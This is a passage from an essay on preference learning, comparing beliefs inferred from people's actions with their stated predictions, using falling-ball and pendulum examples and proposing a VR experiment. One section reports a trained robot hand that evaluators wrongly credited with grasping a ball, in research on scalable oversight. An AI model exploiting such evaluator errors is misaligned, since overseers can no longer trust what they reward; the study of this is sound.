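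$$\frac{1-\alpha^t}{1-\alpha}\,c$$

where $c$ depends on how far off the model is, and $\alpha$ on how strongly errors carry over from one step to the next. If $\alpha$ is 0.5, the error never exceeds $2c$, and if it is 0.9, the error never exceeds $10c$.

The result requires $\alpha$ to be below 1, which rules out much of ordinary mechanics. Zolnouri and Cayci define it as

$$\alpha = (1-\kappa_P)(4-3\kappa_\Phi)$$

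where both $\kappa$s lie between 0 and 1. The first, $\kappa_P$, measures how much the possible next situations overlap when the process starts from different places, and $\kappa_\Phi$ measures how similar different situations look to the program. Balls released from different points land in different places, with almost no overlap, so $\kappa_P$ is close to zero. Then $\alpha$ is about $4-3\kappa_\Phi$, which cannot be less than 1. The guarantee suits processes that soon forget where they started, and a falling ball does not.

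Their bound on the error in the reward has two parts. One shrinks as people make more comparisons. The other comes from the faulty model, and more comparisons do not reduce it, just as the observer cannot learn which mark the woman wants by watching more releases at the same pace. In their work, though, the program, not the person, has the physics wrong.

Rawat and Rust report that relatively little work so far has examined whether people fall short because they cannot optimise or because their beliefs are wrong. Asking people what they expect would help to separate the two. *Estimating Individual Responses when Tomorrow Matters* (2023), for example, uses people's stated probabilities directly as evidence of what they believe about their future income. Because people give only a few answers about a whole range of possible incomes, the researchers also have to assume how people spread probability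 across that range.

A limited search of preprints posted since June 2025 found no study that inferred dynamics from people's actions and compared them with the same people's stated predictions. The nearest match, *Inference of Human-derived Specifications of Object Placement via Demonstration* (2025), concerns how people want objects arranged. Its researchers expected people to recognise their own arrangements in a rule inferred from their actions, but not in the rule they had stated. The study compares two accounts of a goal and does not address what people think will happen when they let go of an object.

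The pendulum study by Smith and colleagues is still the closest to the missing comparison. But they chose among five rules they had written in advance, and they always knew that the student wanted the ball in the bucket.

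## Which readout a preference learner should trust

When a person's answers and actions imply different beliefs, a preference learner has to determine which belief underlies the behaviour it is interpreting. It could always use the belief implied by the person's actions, or always the one they state. It could use whichever readout comes from a task like the one in which the person revealed a preference. Or it could treat both as evidence and weigh them with a statistical model.

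### The case for each policy

A learner that relies on actions need not assume that people act on real physics. If someone lets go of an object directly above a known target, the learner can infer that they expect it to fall straight down, and apply that belief when the same person later aims at an unknown target. This policy is attractive mainly because much preference data consists of actions, so the belief and the preference are inferred from the same sort of behaviour. A learner that used the pendulum students' drawings to interpret their bucket placements would have misread most of the students whose drawings raters could classify.

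Statements have a different advantage. What the walking woman says about a falling ball need not depend on where she wants it to land, but inferring her belief from her release requires knowing or assuming her goal. Asking also works for decisions that people make only once. Someone deciding how to cut down a tree beside a house has no record of dropping trees on known targets, but can say which way they expect this one to fall.

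Matching lets a learner rely on actions in one case and statements in another. The learner would use the pendulum students' catches to interpret their releases, and their drawings to interpret a diagram on which they had marked where to put the bucket. No one has to decide whether the catches or the drawings reflect the students' real beliefs.

Modelling both readouts is the best policy in principle, because the other policies are special cases of it. Ignoring what people say, for example, means giving their statements a weight of zero. Learned weights might show that a person's statements predict her written instructions but not her releases. But learning the weights requires data from people whose goals are known. Without such data, modelling both readouts means estimating more unknowns than the simpler policies do, from the same evidence.

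### Testing the argument for matching

According to the argument for matching, a learner needs to know the belief that produced a person's behaviour to infer what the person wanted. Different tasks can draw on different beliefs, even about the same event, so the learner should measure the belief in a task like the one that supplied the preference data. The argument also depends on an unstated assumption that similar tasks draw on similar beliefs.

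A learner does not always need the belief. If it only has to predict what a person will do next in the same surroundings, it can copy the pattern of past behaviour without asking what the person wants or expects. Rawat and Rust explain why this stops working when the surroundings change. For any reward $r$ and any function $h$ that assigns a number to each situation, one can construct another reward:

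$$r_h(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,T(s' \mid s,a) - h(s)$$

Under the dynamics $T$, both rewards lead to exactly the same behaviour. Under other dynamics they may not.

Suppose $h$ is 5 at a bridge and zero everywhere else, and $\gamma$ is so close to 1 that we can ignore it. Under the constructed reward, a driver who takes the bridge road from a fork gains 5 extra points, then loses them on leaving the bridge. The total for crossing is the same under both rewards, so nobody watching the driver could tell them apart. Now suppose a barrier sends cars on the bridge road back to the fork. The constructed reward still gives 5 extra points for taking that road, but the car never reaches the bridge, so it never loses them. A machine that had learned this reward might drive up to the barrier again and again.

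A person's false belief can cause the same trouble even without a barrier. A machine that plans with real physics acts in a different world from the one the person had in mind. So a learner that models physics more accurately than the person it will act for has good reason to find out what that person expected.

There is reasonable evidence that different tasks can draw on different beliefs, although it is stronger for groups than for individuals. A sceptic could reply that the pendulum students had only one belief and that drawing expressed it poorly. Matching might still work even then. If drawing flattens a curved path the same way every time, a plan based on a drawing will contain the same flattened path, and the learner needs to know about it to make sense of the plan. But if drawing errors are random, an error in one drawing will not recur in the plan, and measuring it would mislead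 the learner. The pendulum students drew each path once, so we can't tell from their data whether such errors are consistent or random.

The weakest part is the unstated assumption that people use the same beliefs in similar tasks. Catching and releasing the pendulum ball fitted the same physics, which supports it. In the spring game, however, one group pressed as if its beliefs about the same spring had changed considerably between blocks, so a learner that assumed the same spring meant the same belief would have carried over the wrong one. Two tasks can look almost identical and still differ in whatever determines which belief people use, and nobody has a general way to tell in advance. A careful learner would therefore have to test whether beliefs from one task predict behaviour in the other when the goal is known.

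### Separating a false belief from a dislike

Another objection is that inferring a belief from an action requires assuming what the person wanted, and if that assumption is wrong, the inferred belief may be wrong too. Even when an experimenter has named the target, people may have private aims, such as saving effort or avoiding one kind of miss.

Straub, Niehues and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Decision-Making Using Neural Amortized Bayesian Actors*, studied how far an observer can separate beliefs from such costs. A person may stop short of a target because they expect targets to be close or because they especially dislike overshooting. The same difficulty arises when the belief is about how objects move rather than where targets tend to be. The researchers simulated people who had an expectation about distance and for whom an overshoot was about 2.4 times as bad as an undershoot of the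 same size. From the responses alone, they could not determine how much the expectation and the dislike of overshooting each contributed. When they supplied the true value of one, their estimate of the other became more accurate.

They also fitted the model to three sets of human data and showed one participant from each. The person throwing bean bags threw too far for near targets and not far enough for distant ones. An expectation that targets lie near the average distance would explain both errors, while a dislike of overshooting would not explain the long throws. For the person sliding a puck, the data were too weak to distinguish between the possible cost functions. For the third person, who tried to produce a given force, the inferred belief depended heavily on which cost function the researchers assumed.

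Their remedy is to vary something that changes the influence of the belief but not the penalty on effort. When people see a target less clearly, they should rely more on what they already expect. One simulation used two levels of visual uncertainty and a person who expected targets at a typical distance of 1.5 units. By the researchers' formulas, this person would estimate a target at 3 units to be at about 2.6 on the clear display and 2.1 on the unclear one, while the effort penalty stayed the same. The method could estimate both the expectation and the penalty well with 45 trials at each level, but they were harder to separate with 90 trials at a single level.

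The observer can vary the walking woman's pace. Suppose she lets go of the ball 60 centimetres before a known mark. She may expect the ball to travel forward to the mark, or she may expect it to fall straight down and want it to land 60 centimetres short, perhaps because something fragile stands behind the mark. At half the pace, the ball would travel only 30 centimetres. If she expects it to travel forward, she should now let go 30 centimetres early, but if she is protecting the fragile object, she should still let go 60 centimetres early. Entanglement with reward is therefore a reason to measure action-implied beliefs under several conditions rather than give up on them, although this takes more work than collecting answers.

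### One answer and one practice drop

How much each readout is worth can be worked out for the woman who may be aiming at either of two marks. Her release fits both, so the observer's view of her goal depends entirely on $q$, the probability that the straight-down belief guides her hand. Suppose the observer starts with $q = 0.5$ and asks her where a dropped ball will land. She says it will fall straight down. If people who act on that belief are three times as likely to give this answer as people who act on the right physics, then

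$$q = \frac{0.5 \times 3}{0.5 \times 3 + 0.5 \times 1} = 0.75$$

The observer should now think it 75% likely that she wants the near mark.

The factor of three is an assumption and could easily be wrong. In Krist's study, children who believed that objects fall straight down let go later, which suggests a factor above one. The pendulum counts suggest a factor below one, since 14 of the 19 students who acted on the right physics drew a wrong path, compared with only one of the three who did not. Three students are far too few to estimate the factor, but an observer needs to know it, because if it is one, even a sincere answer doesn't help interpret a release.

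The observer now puts down one mark and asks the woman to hit it with the ball while moving at the same pace as before. She lets go 60 centimetres before the mark. If her release points scatter by 15 centimetres, a release this early is about 3,000 times more likely if she expects the ball to travel forward than if she expects it to fall straight down. After her answer, the odds were 3 to 1 in favour of the straight-down belief, and they are now about 1,000 to 1 against it.

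This calculation assumes that she uses the same belief for both drops. She may not. With a single mark and someone watching, she might rehearse the movement, whereas with two marks she might let go wherever seems sensible. Let $c$ be the probability that both drops use the same belief, and suppose that otherwise the practice drop says nothing about the other one. Then

$$q \approx 0.75\,(1 - c)$$

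apart from a remainder of at most 0.001.

| Probability that both drops use the same belief | $q$ after the practice drop | Probability that she wants the far mark |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.001 | 99.9% |
| 80% | 0.15 | 85% |
| 50% | 0.38 | 62% |
| 0% | 0.75 | 25% |

At 80%, evidence that seemed to favor the far mark by 3,000 to 1 leaves the observer with odds of less than 6 to 1. Ten more practice drops would hardly change this, because they would only provide more information about practice drops. The observer would do better to find out how well practice drops predict the other kind, which requires people whose goals are known in both.

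### Steering, plans and described outcomes

When a person demonstrates steering, a learner should measure their beliefs by having them steer to known goals, as Reddy and colleagues did with Lunar Lander. It should use the same controls as in the demonstration, since people followed one rule when they slid pucks by hand and another when they used a keyboard. If the person is still adapting to the controls, as people were with the rotated cursor, the learner should ask where they are aiming before each movement, even if it otherwise relies on actions.

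The learner may need to make the opposite choice when it interprets a written plan. Suppose the woman writes instructions for a helper who will walk at her pace: "Let go when your hand is above the near mark." If the learner uses the belief that guides her own hand, it will infer that she wants the ball to land at the far mark, 60 centimetres further on. If it uses what she says about falling balls, it will infer that she wants the near mark. The second reading seems better, because people probably write plans using the same rules they use to answer questions. So the learner may have to assume different physics for the same woman, depending on whether it is interpreting her instructions or her movements.

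This is a conjecture, because the experiments on pendulums and walking did not ask people to write instructions. Someone who imagines making the drop while writing might produce a better plan, just as people who pictured themselves tilting a glass gave better answers about when it would pour. A learner could test this by asking people for plans with known targets.

The learner can avoid relying on the woman's beliefs about how the ball falls by describing outcomes and asking her to choose between them. If she says she would rather have the ball on the near mark than on the far one, her answer does not depend on how she thinks it would get there. Her beliefs matter again if the options are actions, such as letting go above the mark or 60 centimetres before it. They can also matter if an outcome is only a step towards something else. If an option is "the ball lands in the flower bed", for example,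 she still has to guess whether the flowers will survive.

### Choosing between clips that stop early

AI developers often learn rewards by showing people pairs of clips and asking which they prefer. A common assumption is that people tend to prefer the clip in which the rewards for everything that happens add up to a higher total. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, argue that this leaves out what viewers think will happen after the clip ends. A chess player may prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen, because that makes a win more likely. The learner should conclude that the player wants to win, not that capturing queens is valuable in itself.

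Their alternative gives each clip a score of

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t,a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The sum covers the rewards within the clip. $V(s_T)$ is the further reward that the viewer expects from the situation at the end, and it can be wrong. The probability of choosing clip A over clip B depends on the difference between their scores:

$$P(A \text{ over } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\text{score}_A - \text{score}_B)}}$$

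Suppose two clips stop just as a walker lets go of a ball. In the first, the hand is directly above the near mark, and in the second, the hand is 60 centimetres short of it. The viewer gives 3 points to the ball landing on that mark, cares about nothing else, and believes that balls fall straight down. Neither clip contains any reward, but $V$ is 3 for the first and zero for the second, so the viewer chooses the first about 95% of the time. A learner that counts only rewards within the clips would infer that the viewer likes the walker to release balls above marks. A machine that acted on this would miss the mark by 60 centimetres every time.

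Marklund and Van Roy estimate $r$ and $V$ together from the choices. They prove that, under certain conditions, any pair that reproduces all of a person's preferences between clips contains a reward that correctly ranks whole futures for that person. One condition is that the person expects the effects of each clip to fade in the long run, which excludes permanent effects such as a broken vase.

In a test of the method, two simulated people both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a five-by-five grid. One believed that walls stopped the robot, and the other believed that the robot could pass through a wall and come out on the opposite side. They made different choices between three-step clips, but the method recovered the same reward from each. It needed roughly 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, on a scale where rewards ran from 0 to 1. At five seconds a choice,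 one person would need about 21 hours. The method learned more slowly when expectations about the future influenced the choices more.

Preference learning was faster when the clips in each pair ended in the same situation. The two values of $V$ are then equal and cancel, so the viewer's beliefs about the future no longer affect the choice. For the dropped ball, this would mean comparing clips that both end with the ball at rest in the same place. Such comparisons are useful for learning what the viewer likes about the way the ball gets there.

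A shared final picture may not be enough, however. Zolnouri and Cayci point out that two histories can end with the same observation but lead to different beliefs about what is actually happening. For example, two clips may end with a ball in the same spot on the screen but moving at different speeds, and a viewer who noticed the difference would expect different continuations.

Estimating $V$ from the choices is an extreme form of matching, since the belief comes from the same data as the preference. The learner doesn't need to ask viewers for a prediction or have them act. This works because clips show some of the outcomes, whereas a record of someone's actions may not show whether they got what they wanted. Estimating $V$ this way is also an exception to the claim that a learner must know the belief before it can infer the reward.

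But all the choices came from simulated people who followed the rule that the method assumes. Real viewers may instead judge each move by how much worse it is than the best one available. Marklund and Van Roy show that their method can also fail if viewers judge moves this way and have wrong beliefs. The person who thinks the robot can pass through walls might rate moving into the left wall as excellent, and the method would record that move as rewarding in itself.

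### When evaluators misread what happened

Viewers can also be wrong about what they have just seen. In an early experiment, an AI system was trained to grasp a ball with a simulated robot hand. Evaluators watching video sometimes thought the hand was holding the ball when the hand was only in front of it, and they rewarded the wrong behaviour. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest treating the feedback as a judgement of what the evaluator believed had happened, so that praise for a hand that only appeared to hold the ball counts in favour of grasping.

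They assume that people think about a recording in terms of features, such as whether the hand grasped the ball. If $R_\omega$ is how much the evaluator likes feature $\omega$, and $\epsilon_\omega(o)$ is how strongly they believe that it was present in recording $o$, then the evaluator's score for the recording is

$$G(o) = \sum_\omega \epsilon_\omega(o)\,R_\omega$$

Even when a learner knows what an evaluator believes, it can't always work out what the evaluator likes. Suppose an evaluator cares about whether the hand grasps the ball and whether it moves gently. The evaluator believes the hand did both in every recording, and gives each one a score of 3. Grasping might be worth 2 and gentleness 1, or grasping might be worth 5 and gentleness −2, so the learner can't tell what a rough grasp is worth. If the evaluator believes that the hand in another recording grasped the ball roughly, and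 scores it 2, the learner can infer that grasping is worth 2 and gentleness 1. This works even if the hand didn't really grasp the ball, as long as the learner knows what the evaluator believed.

Lang and Forré prove more generally that the ambiguity disappears if people's beliefs about the recordings vary enough to reconstruct every combination of features that can really occur. Adding recordings that all produce the same belief does not help.

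Asking evaluators what they believe seems the natural choice for this kind of data. An evaluator who has just scored a recording can say whether the hand was holding the ball, which is the judgment behind the score. Answering that is also much easier than drawing a path. Lang and Forré choose features partly because they think it unrealistic that people assign probabilities to whole sequences of events, but they do not test any way of measuring the beliefs. They acknowledge that nobody can specify a person's features exactly, and propose that large general-purpose AI models might supply an approximate set rich enough to include them.

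A viewer can both misread a clip and wrongly predict how it would have continued. Marklund and Van Roy leave misreading aside and suggest combining the two approaches. A learner would then have to distinguish what the viewer thinks happened, which it can ask about, from what the viewer expects next, which it may have to infer from choices.

### What comparisons in games can contribute

Experimental economists have compared the beliefs people state with beliefs inferred from how they play games (e.g. Nyarko and Schotter, 2002; Costa-Gomes and Weizsäcker, 2008; Rutström and Wilcox, 2009). Games suit this comparison well because the experimenter sets the payoffs, so the reward is known at least approximately, as it was in the study of tennis serves. Players can also state their expectations as numbers, since these are usually the chance that an opponent will make a particular move.

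Such comparisons can't settle which readout to trust for a falling ball, whatever their results. A player choosing from a short list of moves can reason about them in words and use the same reasoning to state a belief. If the move and the stated belief still disagree, the player may have paid more attention to one question than the other. The walking woman's answer, however, disagrees with a timed, perhaps practised movement. A remedy that worked in a game, such as giving people time to think, might therefore improve her answer without changing her movement.

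In a repeated game, an opponent may change strategy, so a player may have good reason to change beliefs between rounds. Gravity does not change, so when a person drops balls differently in two blocks of trials, an experimenter has more reason to look for a change in the task, the controls or the person's attention.

The method does carry over. An experimenter can fix the payoffs, collect both readouts from the same people and test which one predicts what they do next. Some precautions also carry over. For example, asking people for a belief may change how they act afterwards, so some participants should act without being asked.

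### An experiment that could decide

Researchers could turn the walking drop into such a test in virtual reality. Participants would carry a virtual ball along a path and release it, and the ball would vanish as it left the hand. They wouldn't see where it landed until the end of the experiment, so they couldn't learn the right release point by trial and error.

Each person would drop balls while walking, trying to hit single marks at several speeds and from several heights. Because the goal of each drop is known, the experimenter could work out the dynamics that best explain the drops. The same person would also watch similar drops from the walker's viewpoint, mark on the floor where each ball will land, and describe its path in words. Both tasks should show the same scene and pay the same for accuracy. People should mark each landing place several times, so that the experimenter can separate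 a consistent false prediction from noise. Half of the participants would make the predictions first. Another group would make no predictions until the end, to show whether being asked changes the drops.

The experimenter would then assign each person one of two marks to hit, written on a card that the preference learners would not see. At each pace and height, the marks should be as far apart as the ball travels forward during its fall. Otherwise the learners could infer the goal from the release point, regardless of the person's beliefs. Each person would make some drops, write instructions for a helper, and choose between pairs of clips that stop at the release. They would also choose between described landing places, as a check that they had accepted the goal on the card.

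Five learners would try to infer what was on the card. One would assume real physics, as standard inverse reinforcement learning does, and the others would each follow one of the four policies. The learner that models both readouts would set its weights using one group of participants and apply them to another. Each learner would give a probability for each mark, and its score would be the logarithm of the probability it gave to the right one, which penalizes overconfidence. A learner that always gives 85% to the right mark scores an average of −0.16. One that gives 99.9% to a single mark and is wrong one time in ten averages −0.69, about the same as a learner that always gives each mark 50%.

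The learners should also predict behaviour they have not seen, such as releases at a new pace and choices between new clips. With only two marks, a learner can often guess the right goal for the wrong reason. It is much less likely to predict correctly how far the release point will move at a new pace unless it has learned something about what the person expects.

A learner should trust actions if the beliefs from known-goal drops gave the best results for drops, instructions and clips alike, and statements if the predictions did. If the known-goal drops were better for interpreting drops and the predictions were better for interpreting instructions, that would support matching. The clips would be the most informative case, because it is hard to say in advance which readout they resemble. Modelling both readouts would be worth the extra complexity only if it beat matching on people whose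 data had not been used to set the learner's weights.

People whose two readouts agree would add nothing to the comparison, and they may be the majority for this task, since Krist's children tended to act on what they said. The experiment should therefore include a version with the pendulum, where the two readouts often disagreed. It should also repeat some of the drops with people pressing a button instead of opening their hand. If matching worked only when the person used the same control both times, a preference learner would have to measure people's beliefs again for every new device.
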